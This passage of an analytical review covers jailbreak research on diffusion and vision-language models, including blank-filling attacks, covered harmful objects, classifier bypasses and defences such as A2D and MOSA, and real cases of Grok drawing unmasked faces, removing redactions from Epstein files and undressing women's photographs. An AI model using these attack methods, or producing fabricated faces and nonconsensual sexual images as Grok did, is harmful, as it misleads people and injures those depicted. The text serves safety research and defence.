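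|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 62.7 | 50.7 | 55.3 | 38.7 |
| Medium | 68.7 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 57.3 |
| Large | 66.0 | 48.0 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

The medium cover did best in all four columns. Its smallest lead, 2.7 points over the large cover, amounts to four requests out of 150 and could easily be chance, but several other leads are between 13 and 19 points. The researchers also used the medium size in their main experiments. If they chose it because it did best on these same requests, its true lead is probably a little smaller.

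Sima and colleagues think the small cover did worse because it left some of the harmful object visible. That explanation is about what triggers refusals and doesn't depend on perception research. They attribute the drop with the large cover to lost context, which sounds like a failure of completion. But the harmful word stayed legible in every picture, so a model could still read what the subject was. It may have identified the subject but lost the details that make an answer specific, or drifted off topic.

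With text, the pattern varies between studies. Wen and colleagues changed the length of each blank but kept the surrounding words the same. Very short blanks worked poorly on all four diffusion models, and very long ones often did worse than those in between. The results resemble the predicted curve, but they came from changing the room for an answer, not the visible evidence. A very short blank can't hold a set of instructions, and Wen and colleagues suggest that very long ones fill up with irrelevant or meaningless text.

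Mo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrustLDM*, a set of trustworthiness tests for diffusion language models, also found that the share of harmful answers can rise and then fall as replies get longer. When they supplied no part of the reply, the share rose from about 1% for short replies to about 14% for the longest. When they placed misleading text after the blank, it peaked at 75% on one test set, then dropped sharply at the longest length because the models had begun to write repetitive or meaningless text. A peak is therefore weak evidence that a model completes things as people do.

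In *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) blanked out varying numbers of words in harmful answers that another model had written, then asked LLaDA to restore them. Success fell from 97.75% with the fewest words hidden to 97.0%, 96.5% and then 85.5% with the most. The perceptual account predicts this fall, because the visible words were part of the answer itself and hiding more of them removed real evidence. But the high starting rate has a simpler explanation: with few words hidden, most of the finished document was harmful text that LLaDA had not written.

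The first prediction has modest support from pictures. For text, the results of Gan and colleagues support only the part that predicts a fall. The kind of text left visible also matters. With about 80% of the reply hidden, scattered words from a real answer got LLaDA to answer 76.0% of the HarmBench requests, while DIJA's more generic headings got it to answer 60.0%.

### Where the gap is

The second prediction was that covering a part that the context determines would matter more than covering parts at random. In the covering study, covering the relevant part did better than covering a random place by 13 to 22 points, for all three models and both subjects.

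The result is in the predicted direction, but it could have other explanations. A targeted cover hides what might trigger a refusal, while a random one often leaves it in view. A random cover can also lead the reply off topic. Neither explanation requires the hidden part to be predictable. The researchers placed the targeted cover over the part of the picture that another model attended to most when it read the request. That part is relevant to the request, but the surroundings may or may not make it predictable. A proper test would cover equally harmful objects in scenes that make the object obvious and in scenes that don't.

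Gan and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of context. They compared replies that had visible words scattered throughout with replies that had the same share of visible words but one long gap. Scattered words led to more harmful completions in every comparison. At one level of hiding, the difference was 58.3 points on HarmBench and 18.0 points on JailbreakBench. Scattered words provide some evidence close to every blank, which is missing in the middle of a long gap.

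This result fits the general idea that context determines the completion, but the support ratio, a more exact perceptual measure, doesn't predict it. The ratio is the share of an edge that is physically present. If it carried over to text, it would be the same for scattered missing words and one long gap, so it would predict no difference between them. The familiar fact that nearby words limit the choice of the next one explains the result better.

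Mo and colleagues tested how much the text after a blank matters. The table shows the percentage of 50 harmful requests that two models answered, averaged over six filling orders.

| Text supplied with the blank | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| A safety warning after it | 36 | 5 |
| A short misleading sentence after it | 73 | 11 |
| The same sentence, and an agreeable opening before it | 90 | 60 |

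A warning about the harm an answer could do made LLaDA more likely to answer. This makes sense if the model is filling a gap rather than treating the warning as advice, because a warning about a plan's consequences suggests that the plan comes just before it. Similarly, a later word in the sentence determined whether Warren's listeners heard "wheel" or "peel".

The effect was much weaker on Dream, which mostly resisted until the researchers also supplied the opening. This fits the earlier evidence that much of the effect comes from removing the natural place for a refusal. The order of filling also mattered. Averaged over four models, the short sentence led to harmful answers 54% of the time when the models filled the blanks from right to left, starting next to that sentence, and 35% to 41% of the time in the other orders. On LLaDA, longer text after the blank was less effective than the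 short sentence, apparently because the model continued that text's theme instead of answering the request.

Completions depend on where the visible evidence lies, and the second prediction has the best support of the three about what a user hides. But the evidence shows only that context matters in general. No study has yet varied how predictable the hidden part is while keeping its harmfulness the same.

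### How visible the gap is

People recognise partly hidden objects better when they can see what is hiding them, which led to the prediction that a marked gap would help models too. The only direct evidence from attacks is a comparison of two cover colours. Sima and colleagues found that attacks had a success rate about 7 points higher when the cover stood out from the picture than when it could blend into dark areas. The difference was ten or eleven requests out of 150 each time, in the same direction for both models and both subjects.

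Both covers were visible, however, so this compares a clear mark with a less clear one. The instruction also referred to the cover, so a model that finds the cover easily can follow the instruction more easily. To test the prediction, researchers would need to compare a patch with a seamless edit that removes the same object. The pictures with replaced objects were edits of this kind, but the researchers used different requests, models and judges for them, so the rates can't be compared directly.

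Yun and Yang's work on harmless pictures suggests that the kind of cover affects how well models complete a hidden object. When GPT-4o could see the object in front, such as a rider or a piece of broccoli, it often included that object in its description of the hidden part, and the image generator then drew it. Painting over the object in front but keeping its outline mostly prevented this error. People rarely confuse a cover with the thing it covers, so a natural cover may help them but mislead a model. No one has tested whether a marked gap helps models more than an unmarked one.

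### Typical completions

The fourth prediction was that models would supply what usually goes in a place, whatever was really there. The harmless tests support it well. The newest Claude models reported a triangle that the drawing didn't produce, and GPT-4o turned 20 bread rolls into a square of 16. In one of the failures Yun and Yang report, GPT-4o described a partly hidden woman and added a microphone that wasn't in the picture because it would have suited the scene.

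The hidden part often has several reasonable completions. A cat partly hidden by a sofa, for example, might be asleep, sitting up or stretching (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Reasoning-Driven Amodal Completion*). According to the paper, rerunning an image generator with a new random seed mostly changes fine detail and seldom changes the posture. The paper's system therefore uses a language model to list several possibilities with a confidence for each. If nobody chooses one, the system draws the one with the highest confidence, so the default result is typical by design.

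Fan and colleagues also criticise the usual ways of scoring such pictures. Many measures mainly check whether the visible part has stayed the same, and can give a higher score to an object that the generator left incomplete. Their own measure is based on whether the object is whole and whether the new part fits the visible part. It agrees better with human judgement, but an invented part could also score well if it looked convincing.

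The attack studies have the same limitation. Their judges rate whether an answer is harmful and on topic, but don't compare it with what the researchers hid. An attack might still count as a success if the model guessed the wrong object and gave dangerous advice about it. The fourth prediction is well supported for harmless content, but no one has measured how often harmful completions recover what was hidden.

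### Completion that nobody asked for

People complete a notched circle even when they are trying to find the notch. If models did the same, they would represent a covered lock pick even while describing the man's coat. No study has tested this. Qwen3-VL-8B leaned towards "weapon" for a picture in which a banana had replaced the weapon, but the researchers had asked it to name the object, and that task gave it a reason to infer what belonged there. In the attack studies, the instructions told the models to work out the missing part.

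The limited evidence so far is against the fifth prediction. The 2024 models scored below chance on partly covered shapes, which suggests that they compared the visible parts without completing the shapes first. In the covering study, the instruction to infer the covered part also had the largest effect, which would be odd if models inferred it anyway. But a model could represent the hidden thing without using it in its answer, so testing the prediction requires measuring the model's internal activity while it answers an unrelated question.

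### What perception research adds

Most of the results so far follow from the simpler claim that models fill gaps with whatever is likely given the context. This explains why completions are typical, why nearby words help and why success drops when the evidence is removed. The rise in success with a larger cover follows from the premise about refusals. If models turn out to do better when the cover is visible, that could also follow from ordinary reasoning, since a patch explains why an object can't be seen, while a seamless edit gives no hint that anything is missing.

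Perception research would add more if models completed things automatically, or if their completions persisted despite what they had been told, as people's do with the impossibly long horse. The most suggestive result of this kind comes from illusions of size, brightness and colour, in which nothing is hidden. Watanabe told Sonnet 5.5 that two lines were the same length and then asked which looked longer. Across the illusions with two possible sides, when the model could reason first and named a side, its choice matched the one people would make 85% of the time. When asked which was actually longer or brighter, it gave the illusory answer in fewer than 1% of cases.

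People respond to the same figures in the same way. But the training data contain many descriptions of how such figures look to people, and Watanabe accepts that the models may simply have learnt to repeat them.

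## Covered faces and bodies of real people

A wrong guess about a real person can hurt someone, unlike a wrong guess about a covered lock pick, which is merely useless, because other people may believe it or spread it knowing it is false. In early 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to draw the face behind a federal agent's mask, the faces under black boxes in Justice Department files, and women's bodies under their clothes. Grok often complied, although it could not determine from the pictures what the hidden parts really looked like.

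### Why a generator cannot retrieve a covered face

An older method for sharpening blurry faces shows what a generator does when it has to supply a face that it can't see. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, start with a picture of a face only 16 pixels wide and 16 pixels high, and produce a sharp one of 1,024 by 1,024. Their program searches through the faces that an existing generator, StyleGAN, can draw, until it finds one that matches the blurry picture when shrunk. If *G* is the generator, *z* the list of numbers it draws a face from, *DS* the shrinking step and $I_{LR}$ the blurry picture, the program looks for any *z* with

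$$\|DS(G(z))-I_{LR}\|_p^p\le\epsilon$$

The left side measures how far the shrunken face is from the blurry one, and ε is a small tolerance.

The real face doesn't appear anywhere in this condition. Each pixel of the blurry picture gives little more than the average of 4,096 pixels in the sharp one. Four pixels with brightness 100, 100, 100 and 100 might be plain skin, and four with 40, 160, 40 and 160 might be the edge of an eyebrow, but both sets average 100. When Menon and colleagues started the search from different random points, they got visibly different faces that all shrank to the same blurry picture.

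Bayes' rule shows what decides between them. If two faces $h_1$ and $h_2$ fit the visible evidence *v* equally well, the evidence cancels out:

$$\frac{P(h_1\mid v)}{P(h_2\mid v)}=\frac{P(v\mid h_1)\,P(h_1)}{P(v\mid h_2)\,P(h_2)}=\frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)}$$

When a dim, blurry picture fits a white face and a Black face equally well, the result depends on how often the generator draws each kind of face. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10.1% were Black, which would make the white face about seven times as likely to come out. Menon and colleagues noticed a bias of this kind in their own results, ruled out several possible faults in their search, and concluded that it probably came from StyleGAN. Vice describes a model that made Barack Obama look white when it reconstructed a pixelated picture of him.

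PULSE's invented faces were very convincing. Forty people rated picture quality from 1 to 5 and gave them an average of 3.60, against 3.74 for real high-resolution photographs. But by a standard measure of closeness to the original, they were less accurate than ordinary blurry enlargements, which add no detail. PULSE scored 22.0 and enlargement scored 23.4, where higher is better. Menon and colleagues gave this measure little weight because they were aiming for realism, but it matters to someone trying to identify a person.

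Earlier methods produced blurry faces because they were trained to minimize average error. The best output under that training is the average of all the faces that fit the evidence, and averaging blurs the features that differ among them. The blur therefore shows where the evidence is insufficient, and a generator that replaces it with crisp detail removes that warning.

In the description published with the program, Menon and colleagues warn that it makes imaginary faces and "will not help identify or reconstruct the original image". They also claim their results show that face recognition from blurry pictures is impossible, which goes too far. A blurry picture may still rule out some people on a short list, even if it lacks the detail a generator would need to reconstruct the face.

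A mask or a black box gives a generator even less information about the face than a blur does. A blurred picture still shows the average colour of each part of the face, whereas a face inpainted over an opaque box only has to join up with the hair, ears and neck. Generators have improved a great deal since 2020, but a better one still can't recover information that the picture doesn't contain. It could draw the right face only if something else in the picture, such as a name badge, identified the person and it had been trained on photographs of them.

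### When inference does find the truth

Other hidden facts leave enough traces for a model to work them out. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich asked language models to infer attributes such as location, income and sex from the comments on 520 Reddit profiles. GPT-4's first guess matched human labellers' answers about 85% of the time. One of the paper's examples is a comment about waiting to make a hook turn at a junction, a manoeuvre closely associated with Melbourne.

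Clues like this can identify someone because they multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city has 2 million people and that an anonymous writer mentions being a nurse (one person in 100), living by a certain tram stop (one in 500) and having twins (one in 40). If the three facts are unrelated, the number of people who fit is

$$2{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{500}\times\frac{1}{40}=1$$

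None of the clues gives the person's name, but a model that can look people up, or has learned something about this person, may be able to supply it. This is also completion, and the answer may well be right. The visible part of a masked face has no comparable link to the hidden part, because the same forehead and eyes could belong to faces with many different mouths and jaws.

Face recognition also recovers true facts, by matching a visible face with photographs of people whose names are known. In *We identified more than 400 people in photos from the Epstein files*, Lee (2026) used it on pictures that the US Justice Department had released from its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. About 170 of the people he named had not appeared in earlier reporting. The pictures showed these people's faces but not their names. Lee says his site has fewer false positives than similar public tools,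 which implies that it still has some, so someone has to check the matches even when the face is visible.

In the same files, the Justice Department blacked out the face in a picture of the Mona Lisa. 404 Media's *The DOJ Redacted a Photo of the Mona Lisa* (2026) reports the department's reply that the original has a victim's face laid over the painted one. Without that explanation, it looks as if somebody mistook the painting for a real woman. A person or model filling in the box from context would have wrongly drawn the Mona Lisa's face.

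### The masked agent in Minneapolis

On 7 January 2026, an Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Nicole Good in Minneapolis. He wore a mask in the eyewitness videos. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that within hours, users on X had asked Grok to unmask him, and a picture of a man's bare face was circulating as the agent's.

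Lead Stories (2026) traced the pictures to screenshots of a video in which the agent was masked. Several versions appeared on X, one in a post asking whether anyone had seen this man. No recording showed the agent unmasked before or after the shooting, so there was nothing public to check the face against. An expert told NPR that AI enhancement "has a tendency to hallucinate facial details". PULSE had the same problem, but the newer tools produce much more realistic faces.

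Posts then put a name to the face, identifying the agent as Steve Grove, a name shared by at least two men who had nothing to do with the shooting. One of them told PolitiFact that Meta had removed his personal Facebook account and quickly turned down his appeal. The other is the chief executive and publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, which had to state publicly that the agent had no known affiliation with the newspaper. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1334* records harassment and reputational damage to people who shared the name but not the face.

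Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* reports that the *Star Tribune* later identified the agent as Jonathan Ross. The Department of Homeland Security would not confirm it. The invented face had led people searching online to the wrong name.

The picture can't be blamed for the whole error. PolitiFact found it unclear which accounts had first shared the images, and people can also attach a false name to a masked man. But people can compare a sharp portrait with strangers' profile photographs, and a plausible face will resemble many real ones, so if a thousand people search, some will find a match even though the face belongs to nobody.

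Users could have tested the reconstructed face without the original by comparing independent attempts to recover it. Attempts that disagree can't all be right, but agreement would prove less, because a generator may produce the same typical face each time.

### The redacted faces in the Epstein files

Later that month, the Justice Department published 3.5 million pages from its files on Epstein, with boxes over the faces of many women and children. DW says the faces were covered to protect victims' privacy and spare them further trauma. Users on X asked Grok to remove the boxes. DW found one such post, about a girl pictured with Epstein, with more than 17.6 million views.

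Bellingcat, an investigative collective, reviewed 31 of these requests, made between 30 January and 5 February. Grok produced an image in 27 cases, or 87% (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1511*, 2026). Some of its replies mentioned privacy protections, but it evidently still drew most of the faces.

Bellingcat then contacted X and got no reply, but Grok's behaviour changed. Futurism's *Grok Grotesqueries* reports that Grok did not respond to 14 of the 16 later requests that Bellingcat found, and answered others with completely different images. When a user complained, Grok replied that the identities of minors in the files are hidden for privacy and that it could not unblur or identify them.

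The samples of public posts are small and the two sets of requests were not matched, but a fall this large is unlikely to be chance. The cause is less clear. Grok's explanation reads like a refusal, but requests would also go unanswered if xAI had put a filter in front of the model, and a chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of why it behaved that way.

The change shows that a system can decline a reconstruction request without working out what is hidden. With the covered lock pick, the model had to infer the object before it could tell that the request was harmful. Here the request itself made it clear that somebody had redacted a face, and the files were so well known that the reason was clear too. A system can follow a rule against removing redactions from pictures of victims without guessing what the face looks like.

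Accuracy matters less to that rule than it might seem. CP24 (2026), which carried an interview about the requests with Bellingcat's research director, Giancarlo Fiorella, reported that they led to the spread of false information and fake images. An accurate face would expose a victim, while an inaccurate one could attach the victim's history to a stranger who looked like it, as the Minneapolis picture linked a stranger to a killing. Defending the faces as "only made up" addresses the risk to the victim but not the risk to strangers.

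404 Media notes that the department's release itself exposed some victims, with no inference needed, because it included names and photographs that the department should have hidden.

### What a model draws below a face

Clothes hide a body much as a box hides a face, and a picture of the person undressed is again a completion. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, ran an early test of how a model fills in a body when nobody has asked for anything sexual. They used iGPT, an OpenAI model that generates a picture pixel by pixel, much as a language model generates text. They cropped ten artificial portraits below the neck, five that looked female and five that looked male, and had the model complete each one eight times.

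Of the 40 completions of female faces, 52.5% showed a bikini or a low-cut top. Only 7.5% of the male completions were shirtless or had a low-cut top, while 42.5% wore suits or other career-specific clothes. The model was trained on 1.2 million unlabelled web images, so Steed and Caliskan suspect it picked up how the internet tends to portray women. They describe the test as a qualitative case study. Ten faces are too few to give a reliable rate for any larger group, but a gap of 45 percentage points is hard to dismiss.

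Steed and Caliskan used artificial faces to avoid harming real people. MIT Technology Review's *An AI saw a cropped photo of AOC* (2021) reported the same behaviour with a photograph of a real person, the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which the model completed by showing her in a bikini. The completed picture contained no information about her actual body, but it showed her face, so viewers would have known whom it was supposed to depict.

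Newer results are more mixed. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025) had people rate images that generators made from written descriptions. Raters found images of women significantly less sexualised when the descriptions were neutral than when they were not. Negatively worded descriptions led to more sexualised images of both sexes. So a plain request for a picture of a woman doesn't necessarily produce the kind of image iGPT did.

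Later stages of development can bring the bias back. Developers often tune generators with a reward model, a program that scores how much people would like a picture. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, isolated the effect of the score by leaving the generator unchanged and adjusting only the random noise $\varepsilon$ from which it starts a picture. For a description *p*, they looked for

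$$\varepsilon^*=\arg\max_{\varepsilon}R\big(G(\varepsilon,p),p\big)$$

where *R* is the reward model's score. The descriptions were ordinary, such as a person holding a phone. With PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices between pictures, this tuning raised the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe by an average of 19 points for women and 7 points for men. The increase in bare skin was 2.3 times as large for women. In some examples, a clothed woman gradually lost her clothes as the score went up.

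Neither test starts from a cropped portrait, so they can't show how a current generator would complete one. They do suggest that the default isn't fixed. The body a model adds below the neck depends on its training data and on what its developers rewarded afterwards, and the person's real body affects neither.

### Undressed photographs on X

In late December 2025, users on X began asking Grok to undress women and girls in photographs, or to put them in bikinis and sexual poses. A recently added feature let anyone edit a picture by describing the change. Grok invented bodies for people whose faces were real, whereas the Minneapolis case involved a real event and an invented face.

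Estimates of the scale differ, partly because they count different things:

| Source | What was counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Copyleaks, an AI detection company | Nonconsensual sexualised images in one observed stream, 31 December | About one a minute |
| *New York Times* and Center for Countering Digital Hate | Sexualised images of women that Grok made and shared publicly | At least 1.8 million |
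| Center for Countering Digital Hate | All sexualised images over 11 days | About 3 million, including 23,000 of children |

The first figure comes from Indicator, which notes that Copyleaks called it conservative. The second comes from *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). The third, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2026) published in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children*, is extrapolated from a sample. It equals about 190 images a minute, with one of a child roughly every 41 seconds. Even the lowest total is far more than moderators could review by hand. "Sexualised" includes images of people in bikinis, so these totals are not counts of nude pictures.

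Governments reacted quickly. According to a timeline in Futurism, on 2 January French prosecutors promised an investigation and India's technology ministry demanded action, reportedly giving X 72 hours to say what it had done. Musk's first public comment, the same day, was a laughing emoji. By 22 January several countries had banned Grok, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026).

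X's existing filters were poorly suited to fabricated images. Platforms usually find child sexual abuse material by matching uploads against a database of known illegal pictures, and a new fabrication has no match there. techyes' *X grok ai deepfakes* (2026) reproduces a *Washington Post* passage reporting that an AI-edited picture wouldn't automatically trigger a warning. The *Post* also reported that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management about the undressing tools.

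The technical limits on image generation that xAI announced in January seem to have worked unevenly. In a reporter's test, which techyes also reproduces, Grok refused to put bikinis on photographs of women who had agreed to take part, but did so with the reporter's own picture. Since the edit was the same, the refusal apparently depended on who was in the photograph. Starting with women is sensible if they are most of the victims, but it leaves everyone else unprotected.

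In June, *Wired* found dozens of sexual deepfakes of famous women, and of at least one member of Congress, still available on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) adds that guides to bypassing the limits were circulating openly. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that users had learned to replace direct requests with veiled descriptions. Some of these descriptions may leave the model to infer the nudity, while others may only paraphrase the direct request.

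*Wired* found a few dozen pictures hosted on the site, but this does not show how often Grok refuses. The limits could be stopping nearly all attempts or hardly any, depending on how many people tried. Nobody outside xAI has published a matched test that reports the number of attempts, and Canada's privacy commissioner said he had yet to see evidence that the new limits were effective.

The harm doesn't depend on whether the body is accurate. A woman whose colleagues receive such a picture can prove that it is false and still have to work with people who have seen it. Some of the pictures could hardly have deceived anyone. Gizmodo and Indicator both report that Grok put a bikini on an image of Renee Good's dead body, which is cruel even if nobody believes the picture is real. A judge that scored these pictures on accuracy would rate almost all of them as failures.

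### The law on invented images

Under American federal law, publishing a fake nude of a real person can be illegal even if it doesn't resemble their actual body. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, to publish an intimate picture of an identifiable adult without consent, including one made with AI. An AI picture is covered only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from an authentic one. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to take such pictures down within 48 hours of a valid request.

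The Grok episode exposed two gaps in the act. Its definition of an intimate picture requires nudity or sexual conduct, so many of the bikini pictures probably fall outside it. The act applies to people who publish pictures or threaten to, but not to a company whose tool draws them on request.

Minnesota tried to close the second gap by banning apps and websites that make explicit images of real people without their consent. xAI challenged the law and got it blocked before it took effect, as gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026) reports. The outlet expects the dispute to center on the First Amendment, because American courts have sometimes treated creating digital content as protected speech. If that argument succeeds, states will find it much harder to stop a model from generating a fabricated picture than to punish people for spreading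 it.

Victims are also suing under other laws. In September 2026, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleged that Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. Musk denied knowing of any naked images of minors that Grok had produced (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). In November, several more plaintiffs alleged that Grok had made naked images from photographs taken of them as children (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*). The courts have yet to rule on these allegations.

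A central question in such cases is who made the picture. xAI has put part of the blame on its customers. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) describes the company suing one of them over abuse images while facing lawsuits itself. The user chose the photograph and the request, but the model generated the body, so a company that sells the completion will find it hard to argue that it had no part in the content. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, told investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for pending legal complaints, some of them about Grok.

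### The law on inferred facts

Privacy law protects the person depicted, so it can apply whether a model invents what her covered body looks like or infers it correctly. Canada's privacy commissioner preliminarily concluded that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by not building suitable safeguards into Grok from the outset, according to InternetUA. On that view, an invented image of a real person's body can violate her privacy even though it reveals nothing true about her.

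The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers any information relating to an identifiable person and requires organisations to keep it accurate. People wrongly linked to a crime, like the two men named Grove, may therefore have a claim. The regulation also protects people whom a model describes correctly. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian rule that made officials publish their partners' names. It held that a name counts as sensitive data if readers can infer someone's sexual orientation from it. California's privacy law also counts inferences as personal information when a business draws them to build a profile of a consumer.

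These rules were written mainly for organisations that keep files on people, and they are hard to apply to chatbots. When a user asks a model where the writer of an anonymous comment lives, the inference may exist only in a single reply, and the European regulation may exempt the user as a private individual engaged in a purely personal activity. The developer may not know whether the answer is true or whom it concerns. People can ask a company to correct or delete a record about them, but they are unlikely to be able to object to a guess that a chatbot gave a stranger and that they never saw.

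## Where a safeguard can act: on the request, on the blank or on the output

A developer who wants to stop a model from explaining how to use the lock pick under the grey patch can intervene at three points. A check on the request runs before the model answers, when neither the words nor the picture shows the pick. Training can teach the model to stop when filling a gap would produce something harmful. A check on the output runs once the model has begun to write, when the instructions for picking the lock are usually in plain words. The output is therefore the easiest place to catch harm that involves a hidden referent or a hidden answer, but a poor place to catch a wrongly unmasked person, because an invented face looks like any other face.

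### Checks on the request

An input classifier is a separate model that reads each request and blocks those that look harmful. It can act before the main model writes anything, and it can use a user's stated purpose, which may not show in the reply. It could also catch many blank-filling attacks on diffusion models, since DIJA doesn't disguise the harmful request.

An input classifier can check only the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers got past one of Anthropic's input classifiers by scattering pieces of a harmful request through harmless material and having the model reassemble them. The input contained every piece, so the model had to decode the request but not fill in anything missing. When a patch hides the lock pick, no part of the input names it, and the classifier has to infer the object just as the main model does.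 Classifiers are usually smaller than the models they protect, so they will probably be worse at this.

Even a classifier that made the best possible guess would block too much. In the earlier invented example, the kneeling man's covered hand held a lock pick 61% of the time, so a classifier that blocked every such picture would be wrong the other 39% of the time. An output check runs after the model has replied, so it can let through a reply about a stuck key.

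Requests about hidden facts are easier to judge in advance because, as with the Epstein files, the wording alone shows that the user wants a redaction removed.

### Training the model at the blank

Jeung and colleagues put the safeguard in the blanks themselves. Their method, A2D, keeps the usual training on random blanks but changes the target when the text is a harmful answer, so that the model learns to put an end-of-text marker in every blank. If *x* is the request, *y* the answer and $\tilde{y}$ the answer with a set *M* of blanks, training lowers

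$$-\sum_{i\in M}\log q(y_i^*\mid x,\tilde{y})$$

where the target $y_i^*$ is the end-of-text marker if the answer is harmful and the original token otherwise.

If bread were a forbidden subject, a model trained this way would fill "Leave the dough in the [blank] for one [blank]" with two end-of-text markers. Because the blanks fall in random places, the model learns to stop at whichever blank it fills first. The share of blanks also varies, so the model learns to stop even when most of the harmful answer is already in place, which is when ordinary safety training had lost its effect. The 30,000 training examples also include safe answers, some of them to harmful requests, and for those the model learns to restore the original words.

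The choice of marker mostly affects how useful the model remains. Jeung and colleagues also tried filling harmful blanks with the word "the", with a rarer word, and with a symbol that the model had never seen. DIJA's success rate was 3.1% or lower each time, but scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, were between 55.3% and 60.5%, compared with 63.2% for the end-of-text marker. Models already use that marker to pad short texts, which may be why the new use has so little effect on their other abilities.

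The table shows attack success rates on HarmBench, in per cent, before and after A2D training. PAIR is an attack in which another AI model keeps rewording the request.

| Attack | LLaDA, before | LLaDA, after | Dream, before | Dream, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 14.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | 77.5 | 12.3 | 11.0 | 3.8 |
| ReNeLLM | 56.5 | 16.7 | 41.5 | 9.4 |
| Forced opening | 69.6 | 1.9 | 64.0 | 0.0 |
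| Blanks (DIJA) | 82.9 | 1.3 | 84.4 | 0.0 |

A2D stopped nearly all the attacks that put text into the reply, but fewer of those that disguise the request. An input classifier would do roughly the reverse with DIJA. The order in which the models filled the blanks made almost no difference. On LLaDA, DIJA succeeded at most 1.3% of the time in any of five orders.

Jeung and colleagues also gave the models harmful documents that were complete except for one sentence. A2D kept the attack success rate near zero on all three models, while the other training methods left it above 60% on Dream. But most of the harm in such a document is in the text the user already has, so withholding the missing sentence protects less than one might infer from these figures.

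The models lost little ability. LLaDA's average on general-knowledge tests fell from 66.6% to 66.2% and its maths average from 41.4% to 40.6%, while its coding average rose from 32.6% to 35.0%. LLaDA-1.5 had the largest drop, from 46.9% to 44.8% in maths.

False alarms are harder to assess. The retrained models refused none of the requests in XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. On 70 long requests that look harmful but aren't, LLaDA answered 39 before the training and 33 after, LLaDA-1.5 answered 32 and 38, and Dream answered 10 and 9. None of these requests came with a prepared reply containing blanks, so the results don't show how a retrained model would treat a harmless gap in a document on a dangerous subject, such as a missing date in a history of poison gas. There seems to be a real risk that it would wrongly leave the gap unfilled,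 because the training puts an end-of-text marker in every blank of a harmful answer, even where the missing word was "the".

A2D also lets the software refuse before writing anything. The retrained model gives the end-of-text marker a high probability when harmful content is present, so the software can check that probability at the first blank and stop if it exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, LLaDA-1.5 refused harmful requests six times faster and wrongly refused 1.6% of the XSTest questions. At 0.8, it refused harmful requests 19.3 times faster but wrongly refused somewhat more questions.

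The DIJA researchers tried a simpler kind of retraining. They took about 10,000 harmful requests, made a partly blank document for each, and trained LLaDA to respond with a stock refusal. DIJA's success rate fell from 81.0% to 25.0% on JailbreakBench and from 55.5% to 32.5% on HarmBench. This is a much weaker result than A2D's, even though the training documents came from the same attack as the test. LLaDA's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, also dropped from 32.4% to 27.5%. Because every partly blank document in the training set led to a refusal, the model may have learned to refuse such documents in general, including harmless forms that a company wants it to fill in.

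In 2026, Ma and colleagues tested attacks on their own A2D-trained copy of Dream. An adaptive attack succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 26% and 30% for two fixed methods. The near-zero rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how well A2D would hold up against someone who keeps changing the attack.

### The middle of the reply

A2D treats every position in a reply alike. Xie, Song and Luo (2025), in *Where to Start Alignment?*, argue that protection matters most in the middle of a diffusion model's reply. They forced short phrases into LLaDA's replies to 100 harmful questions. LLaDA often continued briefly from an agreeable opening and then refused. When the phrase came later and belonged to a set of instructions, LLaDA sometimes began with a refusal and then dropped it, apparently to make the reply fit what came later. The attack worked better the later the phrase came.

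The start and the middle got different kinds of phrase, so comparing them mixes the effect of position with that of wording. The rise among the later positions, which all had the same kind of phrase, is better evidence that position matters. It also agrees with the earlier finding that a misleading sentence after a blank leads the model to fill the blank with harmful text.

Xie and colleagues tested whether an attacker could control the middle of the reply by changing only the request. An automated search for wording that would force a chosen opening worked 33% of the time, but only 2% of the time when it targeted the middle. LLaDA can fill blanks in any order but mostly works from left to right, which makes it hard for an attacker to dictate a phrase far into the reply. The developer doesn't have this difficulty because training can target any position.

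Their defence, MOSA, trains LLaDA to place a refusal somewhere between the 20th and 60th tokens. Each step of training uses one refusal $s^+$ and one harmful continuation $s^-$. The software tries each of them at every starting position *k* in that window and rewards the difference between their best scores:

$$R=\max_k\sum_j\log q_{k+j}(s_j^+)-\max_k\sum_j\log q_{k+j}(s_j^-)$$

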